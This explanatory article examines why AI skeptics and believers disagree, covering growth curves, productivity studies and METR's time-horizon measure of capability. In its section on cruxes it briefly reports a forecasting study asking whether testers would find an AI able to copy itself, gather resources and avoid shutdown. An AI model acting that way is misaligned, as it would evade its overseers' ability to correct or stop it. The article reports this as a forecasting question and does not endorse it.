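# AI skeptics, AI believers and the extrapolation of capability trends

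## What do AI skeptics and believers disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do things people use their minds for, such as answering questions, writing software or proving theorems. Most of the systems people now argue about grew out of large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train these models further to work through problems and carry out tasks on a computer. The systems have improved a great deal within a few years. Well-informed people disagree about how much more they will improve and how soon, and their forecasts sometimes differ by decades.

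Believers expect AI to keep improving at the present rate or faster until it matches or passes people at most cognitive work. Skeptics doubt that it will improve fast enough to get there within years. Both labels describe expectations about the future, so a skeptic can use AI all day and a believer can dread what is coming. Both sides often use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of the mental work people can do, and superintelligence, which means AI well beyond the best people. Neither term has an agreed definition, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" means little until the forecaster explains what would count as AGI.

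### Level, rate and impact

AI skeptics and believers disagree about at least three separate matters, though writers on AI often reduce the dispute to one question. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) reduces it to whether AI is "normal", but two people can both answer no and mean quite different things.

One disagreement is about the current level of AI capability. Capability means what a system can do when somebody tries it, as distinct from how many people use it or who makes money from it. Researchers measure it mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, much like exams. Even on current capability, people can agree less than they appear to. *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, a 2025 talk by former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, describes two opposite readings of a well-known chart of AI systems completing longer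 and longer tasks. Some people extend the line and project that AI will complete month-long tasks by 2030. Others object that the systems succeed only half the time, on isolated software and reasoning problems, and conclude that they can learn very little from the chart.

Skeptics and believers also disagree about how fast AI capability will grow, and for how long. Toner divides this into two questions, how far the current way of building AI can go and how much AI can help to improve AI. Someone who thinks current methods can go a long way and AI can help a lot will expect a very different 2030 from someone who thinks "not much" on both questions, even if they have watched the same demonstration.

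Impact is what a given capability does to the economy and society. The blogger Scott Alexander forecasts it separately from rate in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026). He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He calls the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs the diffusion gap, and gives it a 25% chance of being under three years and 50% of being under ten. His reference point is the personal computer, which by his estimate took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most jobs.

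Someone could accept all of Alexander's dates for AGI but expect it to take another forty years to spread through the economy. They would still disagree with him about when AI will affect growth, employment and tax revenue.

### How growth curves work

Most of the dispute is about rate, and rate has a small vocabulary of its own.

Exponential growth means that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. A quantity that starts at L and doubles every d months (its doubling time) reaches L × 2^(t/d) after t months. On an ordinary graph, this growth looks flat for a long while and then shoots upward. That makes it hard to read, so people who plot AI trends often use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value (1, 2, 4, 8) instead of adding to it (1, 2, 3, 4). Exponential growth then becomes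 a straight line, which is steeper when the doubling time is shorter. Readers can easily mistake such a line for steady, modest gains when the quantity is repeatedly doubling.

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve. It looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its inflection point, and then levels off toward a ceiling. The share of households that own a telephone has to follow roughly this shape, since it cannot pass 100%.

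Suppose three people agree that an AI system can now handle tasks that take a skilled person one hour, task length being a common measure of capability. One expects that length to double every four months, another expects it to double once and then stop growing, and a third, more moderate, expects it to double every year. These figures are illustrative, and the table assumes that the single doubling also takes four months.

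| Path | Now | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Doubles every year | 1 hour | about 1.3 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| Levels off after one doubling | 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |

At the fastest pace, task length doubles six times in two years, growing from one hour to 64. A 64-hour task takes eight working days and might be a small software project, while a two-hour task fits into a morning. The first two people therefore agree about the present, but their forecasts for two years from now differ by a factor of 32. Their forecasts for four months from now are identical, and only the moderate's differs.

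### Who stands where

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is a clear example of a believer. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to critics from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, puts the start of such a self-improvement loop two to ten years away. The group's forecasts have moved later since the scenario came out. At that time, Kokotajlo's median year for "strong AGI" (the year by which he thought it as likely as not to exist) was 2028, and his co-authors Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen both had a median of 2031. By November 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033.

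Those later figures come from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kokotajlo's group wrote with its best-known opponents, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay grew out of a two-day workshop at which some of its authors looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and found none. Both sides thought that AI would probably match or outdo human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Neither would have been much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that strong AGI, if built and deployed within a decade, would not be a normal technology. They disagreed about whether that would happen. Kokotajlo's side expects the automation of AI research to bring it about, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would need a long feedback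 loop with the real world, which laboratories cannot speed up.

Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify than their reputation suggests. On their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they warn readers not to take them for AI skeptics. They compare AI to electricity and argue that its impacts will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They add that a disappointing new model should not persuade anyone to adopt their view. These are claims about impact, but the joint essay also makes one about capability, that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs at which people outperform the best AI. By the definition above, this makes them skeptics, though unusual ones, since rising benchmark scores would not count against their view. In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the framework as correct "unless/until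 there's a discontinuity". That is a large exception, because Kokotajlo forecasts a sharp acceleration.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is the skeptic journalists call first. According to the journalist Timothy Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, Marcus argued in autumn 2025 that AI systems make things up, that companies see little return on their AI projects, and that developers would do better with specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Most of this concerns AI's current level of capability and its impact. It bears on the rate of progress only if, as Marcus also believes, the faults come from the method and scaling it up will not fix them.

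Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, likewise doubts that language models lead to human-level intelligence. Toner quotes his view that future AI will stay under human control because people set its objectives. Whether AI will be dangerous is a fourth question, separate from the other three, since someone could expect AI to be brilliant soon and perfectly safe, or to stay mediocre and still do a lot of harm.

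Lee takes a position between the extremes. He finds today's AI impressive and expects it to improve, but thinks it is not very close to human-level intelligence or about to cause massive social change. He found support in an interview that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave that autumn. Karpathy called the coding tools of the day "extremely impressive" but said the industry's "year of agents" would be more like a decade. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence.) He expected that developers would need to make several more major changes to how they train these models. He also argued that the computer and the iPhone can't be seen in economic growth figures because they spread so slowly, and that the same will be true of AI. Both men think AI is already highly capable and improving at a decent rate, but they expect its impact to be modest for some time. Whether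 they count as skeptics depends on how long a period "within years" is taken to mean.

Some people who are called skeptics also dislike the label. After The Algorithmic Bridge praised Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, as one of the responsible skeptics, she commented that she would rather be thought of as an AI scientist, since testing claims is a scientist's job.

### Two attempts to map the split

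In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is openly a believer, sorts people by how many of three propositions they take seriously. He calls the propositions "pills", after "pilled", internet slang for having come round to a view. The "AI pill" is that AI can do what it can already do. The "AGI pill" is that it will be able to do a lot more. The "ASI pill", for artificial superintelligence, is that within our natural lifetimes it will do approximately everything better than we can. Mowshowitz considers two of the four possible positions reasonable: stopping at the second pill, and taking all three.

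The scheme's one strength is that it separates people who have not noticed what current systems do from people who have noticed and expect a plateau. Lumping the two together is probably the most common mistake believers make about skeptics. But Mowshowitz counts "AI stops here" as an invalid position, so the only doubt about progress he accepts as valid is doubt that it will reach superintelligence.

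Mowshowitz also defines the second pill inconsistently. Almost nobody rejects the short version, that AI will do a lot more, and Marcus could accept it. The long version adds that AI will do most digital work, many current jobs will disappear and economic growth will speed up, which are claims about impact as well as capability. One commenter on the essay reasonably asks why the belief that AI will do more than it does today should be called AGI at all. The scheme also has no dates apart from "natural lifetimes". Someone who expects superintelligence in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2065 have taken the same three pills, though they disagree about almost every decision that a government or company faces now. Mowshowitz does say that a sustained period of clearly diminishing returns, in which last year's model no longer felt like a step down, would move him toward the two-pill view.

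The other map, by two political scientists at Georgetown University, leans the opposite way. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the field into "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do so. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, think the change is inevitable, while weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, only think it likely. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast the distant future but fit a different curve. Strong skeptics distrust long-range forecasts altogether, and the paper counts the economist Daron Acemoglu among them. Distinguishing people by how confident they are is useful, and Mowshowitz's map doesn't do it.

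Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement between skeptics and believers to three questions: whether intelligence is possible without biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and what path technology follows. They describe three possible answers to the last question. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than the innovations that overcome them, reaches a steady state if they multiply at the same pace, and becomes a runaway "singularity" if they multiply more slowly. They argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three questions, so the disagreement is fundamentally philosophical.

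That seems right about the history of the cosmos, the scale on which Kurzweil works, but much less right about the next five years. Researchers can measure whether the tasks AI can handle double in length every four months or every year, and the study contains little about such measurements. It also defines its camps by the effect they expect AI to have on society, so a person who expects rapid gains in capability but slow social change doesn't clearly fit into any of them.

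It is most slanted in how it assigns the burden of proof. Fisher and Severini argue that a transformationalist has to defend a claim on all three questions, including continued exponential progress, and that this takes something closer to faith than to science. But a believer in the sense used above needs growth to last only until AI matches people at most work. In the example of the one-hour tasks, the optimist is betting on six more doublings.

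A skeptic who forecasts a plateau is making a bet too, about where the ceiling lies. Fisher and Severini describe a long quarrel between Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who argues that growth under competition always follows an S-curve. Kurzweil grants that any single technology levels off, but thinks that each is followed by another with steeper growth. He says that he and Modis differ only about how long the levelling will take. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of users to settle at around 72%, though he cautioned that the result was notional. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

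## Why does AI's usefulness today not settle the dispute?

Modis and Kurzweil argued about the shape of a curve, but most public argument about AI is about whether today's systems are any good. One person reports that a chatbot invented a court case, another that it wrote a working program in a morning, and each treats the story as evidence of where AI is heading.

Written out in steps, the skeptic's version of the argument goes:

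1. Today's AI makes elementary mistakes, and many companies earn little from it.
2. Whatever holds it back now will still hold it back in ten years.
3. So AI will not match people at most work within ten years.

The believer's version has the same shape:

1. Today's AI does things that few people expected of it, and a great many people use it.
2. It will keep improving at the pace that got it here.
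3. So AI will match people at most work within ten years.

Skeptics and believers usually state and defend only their first premises. These premises are compatible, and anyone who has used these systems for a week has probably seen support for both. The two sides reach conflicting conclusions because of their second premises.

The growth formula from the previous section, L × 2^(t/d), makes the gap easy to see. A finding about present usefulness helps to fix L, the starting level. It doesn't fix d, the doubling time, or tell anyone how long the doubling will last. Suppose a believer says that AI can handle one-hour tasks, and the question is when it will handle 64-hour tasks, which is six doublings away. A skeptic then proves that the true starting level is only 15 minutes. That adds two doublings, which take eight months if the length doubles every four months and two years if it doubles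 every year. Changing the doubling time from four months to a year, with the starting level left alone, delays the date by four years. If growth stops early, the date never comes. (These figures are illustrative, like the earlier ones.)

### Newton and his critics

The journalist Casey Newton made the believer's mistake of inferring AI's future from its usefulness today in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer in December 2024. He divided AI's critics into those who think it "is fake and sucks" and those who, like him, think it is "real and dangerous". As evidence that AI was real, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year. He also listed things AI had done in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice and piecing together fragments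 of the epic of Gilgamesh. These stories, he wrote, had done more than anything else to convince him that AI would transform human life, perhaps radically.

But the list would have been the same if AI had stopped improving the following week. Newton did add that his file of such stories had grown faster as the year went on, though that is a poor measure of change because it depends on how hard he was looking.

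Newton gave better evidence later in the piece. Gary Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, answered incorrectly, and when people tried them on the later GPT-4, it got them all right. Newton also quoted Scott Alexander's 2022 description of a cycle in which a critic names a task that supposedly needs true intelligence, a bigger model does it, and the critic finds a harder one. A record of failures that later models overcame does support the believer's second premise, at least for the years it covers.

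Marcus told Newton that developers train new models on the examples critics publish, so the models get those right but "miss slight variations". In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, his first public reply, Marcus wrote that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had listed GPT-3's weaknesses in 2020, including physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and that nobody had robustly solved any of them. Anyone can test his claim about training by writing new variations of the published examples for each new model. If failures on these variations keep falling, developers are fixing the class of error and not just the published cases.

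Newton attributed to the skeptics a belief that AI's limits are permanent. Marcus rejected it, saying he always tells people that AGI will come, "just not soon", and that it will need new ideas, with language models as one tool among several. His claim is about the limits of a method, which is more careful than claiming "AI can't do this, so it never will". But even a careful skeptic can mistake a temporary failure for a deep one. In his second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus admitted that he had been wrong about Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that a reader can resolve only by common sense. Machines mastered them sooner than he had imagined.

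In the second reply, Marcus wrote that the question "is whether improvements continue at the same pace". He said skeptics acknowledged the rapid gains of 2020 to 2022 but thought later gains were smaller. He cited eighteen months of modest results, including a new version of Google's Gemini that raised a score on the LiveBench benchmark from 34.3 to 35.1. He also cited statements by the heads of Microsoft and Google that further progress would need new breakthroughs.

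This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns the rate of progress, but later results count against it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's Claude models have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Marcus can fairly reply that he allowed for this, because he told Newton that generative AI might improve if developers added something beyond more data and computing power.

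In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, granted that GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3 and that the industry kept hitting its benchmark goals. But he doubted that those successes were central to where the industry was going. He worried that institutions would buy AI before it worked, as police departments had done with ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound. They spent millions on it in the belief that it would inevitably get better, an assumption the believer's argument about AI also needs, but by his account it never became good enough to rely on.

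Karpf also asked whose wrong predictions deserve leniency. Skeptics had underestimated progress, but the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that AI would replace radiologists within five years. Karpf is harder on a wrong prediction when people with more money and power back it. That is a sensible way to decide whom to scrutinise, but it doesn't help predict who will be right. Critics like Karpf fit neither of Newton's two camps, and the education writer Benjamin Riley, in a reply that Willison (2024) summarised, proposed at least nine groups of skeptics instead.

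### How findings about usefulness age

Anecdotes are weak evidence even about the present, but METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent organisation that tests AI systems, ran a careful experiment in the first half of 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the project had over a million lines of code.

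The programmers brought 246 real jobs from their own work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. They predicted how long each would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models of the time. METR measured the effect as the percentage change in average time when AI was allowed, adjusted for how hard the jobs had looked beforehand.

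AI increased the time the programmers took by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists one of 38%. Screen recordings suggest where the time went. When AI was allowed, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

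The trial undermines testimony from people who say that AI has made them much faster, a common kind of evidence for the believers' view. It supports the skeptics less than it seems to. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not imply that later models would fail to speed up the same people on the same projects. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown a few months earlier was believable but that one with the newer models was much harder to believe, though this is the same kind of testimony that the trial discredited.

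METR therefore ran the experiment again, starting in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the outcome in February.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 programmers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
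| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

For the returning programmers, the estimate changed from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up within about a year. But both of the newer intervals include no effect, and METR considers the data very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is. AI's popularity had undermined the experiment. More programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs because they didn't want to do them without it. One admitted to avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. And programmers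 who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long any one job had taken.

Most of these problems hide the cases where AI helps most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates, though nobody knows by how much. The refusals show that programmers like working with AI and expect it to make them faster, but they also expected that in the first trial.

METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. It asked about the value of their work as well as its speed, because AI can lead people to do tasks that are quick but hardly worth doing. In the results, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). On three differently worded questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected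 it to be 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, found a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff, who know about the gap between felt and measured gains, gave the lowest figures of any group in the survey.

A newer study design comes closer to testing what the skeptic and the believer disagree about. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants each had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Comparing AI with no AI measures only how useful it is now, whereas comparing a newer model with an older one measures change, which is needed to estimate the rate of improvement.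 A pilot with one task is weak evidence, but nobody has to give up AI to take part, which removes the problem that made the second trial fail.

### More code, but more of what?

Saving time on a job is only the first step toward a result an employer would notice. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of merged pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

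It is harder to say how much of this came from AI. The study's main estimate, which compares each developer's change after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same month, is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up with use. They regard the company, which had unlimited access to AI tools, as a nearly ideal site, and their results as an upper bound for the industry. The extra pull requests were larger than the old ones and contained more new features and bug fixes, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But the study did not measure the value of the added code.

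It also helps explain METR's first result. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance. The programmers in METR's study had worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

All this code has to be reviewed, and the load on each reviewer at the company doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers approved more of them without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, but that measure would miss damage that takes longer to appear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the public code of 224 organisations. The amount submitted by regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026, while reviewers'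 comments per thousand lines fell by about half. Using AI to review the code may not reduce the strain on reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed a large multinational company and found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up.

AI's gains are larger for individual tasks than for finished products or company earnings. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, estimate that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%.

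These numbers give real support to skeptics about impact, but they are much weaker evidence about capability, because usefulness and capability can change separately. Output at the company that He and colleagues studied grew as developers gained experience with AI, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that experience from that of better models. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, when no new model came out, they found one as large as those that followed real releases. Usefulness could therefore have kept rising for a while even if the models had stopped improving. It could also stay flat while models improve, if reviewers, customers or managers are the bottleneck.

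### Is continued improvement really the crux?

So far the missing premise has been about whether AI keeps improving. Some disagreements about AI would remain even if everyone agreed on the answer.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. In 2023 it brought together 22 people with sharply different views of the danger from AI, and it published the results the next year as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group consisted of specialists, and its median member gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably drastic, by 2100. The other group consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and its median was 0.12%. (The study calls them skeptics, but they were skeptical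 about catastrophe, not necessarily about progress.)

The two groups worked together to find cruxes, which were questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the strongest cruxes was whether testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would close about one percentage point of the roughly twenty-point gap between the groups.

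The two groups largely agreed about where AI capability would end up. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They were also fairly close on harm over the next thousand years, with median estimates of 30% and 40% that AI would have severe effects such as a large fall in population or extinction. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about how fast things go wrong, whether people can respond in time, and how the world behaves more generally.

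The experiment was small, it sorted people by their views on risk, and people who agree about 2100 can still disagree by fifty years about the date. Its results are still some evidence against the view that a few more years of capability data will lead everyone to agree.

The joint essay from the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams supports the same conclusion. Both sides expect benchmark gains to continue, so further gains will not show which is right. McKinsey's flat earnings figures won't either, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption anyway, and Kokotajlo expects the decisive change to begin inside AI laboratories, before most companies have done much with AI. The two sides do disagree about one kind of improvement, whether AI research can speed itself up, but today's benchmark trends do not settle that question.

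Someone like Marcus therefore disagrees with someone like Kokotajlo mainly about whether AI will keep improving. That question is only part of Kokotajlo's disagreement with the Princeton pair.

### When present usefulness does count

Usefulness today can still be evidence about the future if something connects the two, and the most obvious connection is money. Newton treated the industry's spending as a sign that investors had seen something real, while conceding that they sometimes get an entire sector wrong. Spending is a weak sign of quality, but it also affects future models, because revenue from today's models pays for the computers that train the next ones. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the monthly bill for Anthropic's coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Such payments fund further development regardless of how much the customers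 benefit.

Because of the same connection, skeptics can legitimately cite disappointing results. Spending per pull request at that company rose more than tenfold. If enough companies decide that the extra code isn't worth the money, AI developers will have less to spend on the next models, and progress may slow as a result. Karpf argued in 2024 that $20 subscriptions could not pay back the investment and that the industry would have to disrupt whole sectors such as medicine and law. This version of the skeptic's argument does include its second premise, that progress depends on continued spending.

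Usefulness also matters directly when the work is AI research. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Such self-reports have a poor record, so the number is hard to take at face value, and the growth rate of the company's benchmark scores rose far less, by a factor of 1.9. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

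Finally, repeating the same measure of usefulness over time gives evidence about the rate of progress. One benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often human judges find the result at least as good as a paid professional's. According to Human Progress, the best agent managed 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The record then rose to about 4% with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and later tests with stronger supporting software gave 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Fable 5. The latest score is more than six times the first, so the first was not a lasting limit. But three more doublings would take the score past 100%, so this growth must eventually slow.

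## How is a capability trend measured and projected forward?

When the best systems approach 100% on a benchmark, their scores level off even if the systems are still improving. Researchers then need a harder benchmark, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. In 2025 METR proposed a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. It is the length of task at which an AI succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Many public claims that AI capability "doubles" every so many months are based on this measure.

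### From tasks to a time horizon

The method starts with a collection of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes a person three seconds to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, nine minutes to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to rewrite a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs much faster. A program scores every attempt.

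METR then timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and gave them the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that had no usable timing, including 21 of the original tasks.

How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code, and the AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better. A two-hour task, as METR uses the term, is therefore one that takes a competent newcomer two hours.

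Next, each AI attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run counts as a success or a failure, and METR fits a curve that gives the AI's chance of success for any task length:

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ T)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the probability that the AI completes the task.
- T is the task's length in human time.
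- h is the AI's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When T equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one type of problem doesn't dominate the fit.

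METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, an AI with a one-hour horizon would have a 65% chance of success on a half-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. METR also publishes this 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the slope is below 0.25 for most models, METR concludes that the time humans take on a task predicts the AI's success too poorly for a time horizon to be meaningful.

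A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on a single task can be far from even. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

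### From time horizons to a doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b × D

D is the release date in days, a is the height of the line at day zero, and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for models from GPT-2 (2019, with a horizon of two seconds) to OpenAI's o3 (2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes). Their 95% confidence interval is 166 to 240 days. They calculated it by randomly resampling the tasks and runs 10,000 times and recording how much the doubling time changed.

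The slope of the line is more reliable than any single point on it. If the suite contains unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model looks better than it should, which raises the whole line but barely changes its slope. Kwa made the same point in a note for METR (2026), where he complained that readers overstate the precision of the measurements. He said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

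Over short periods, the noise obscures the trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly better. Its author accepts that the trend is visible over several years.

METR has revised its figures twice, and the versions are easy to mix up. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which is explained in its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

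The corrected figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source that reports METR's data file as of 6 October 2026 and lists only recent models. Brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Model | Released | Before the March 2026 correction | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | – |
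| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170–729) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 14.5 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | – | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | – | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) |
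| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | – | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) |

The doubling time depends on the starting year and on the suite.

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1, before correction | Time Horizon 1.1, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | – |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 129 days (104–158) |
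| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | – |

(The 2019 figure for the newer suite borrows the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again.)

Down each column, the pace gets faster as the window gets shorter. That could be a real acceleration, but shorter windows also contain fewer models. Across each row, the pace gets faster because METR changed the tasks. For models released since 2023, the drop from 165 to 131 days came from re-estimating models that already existed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new suite is better, and it probably is, but people quote the pace to the day even though it can change this much with the choice of tasks.

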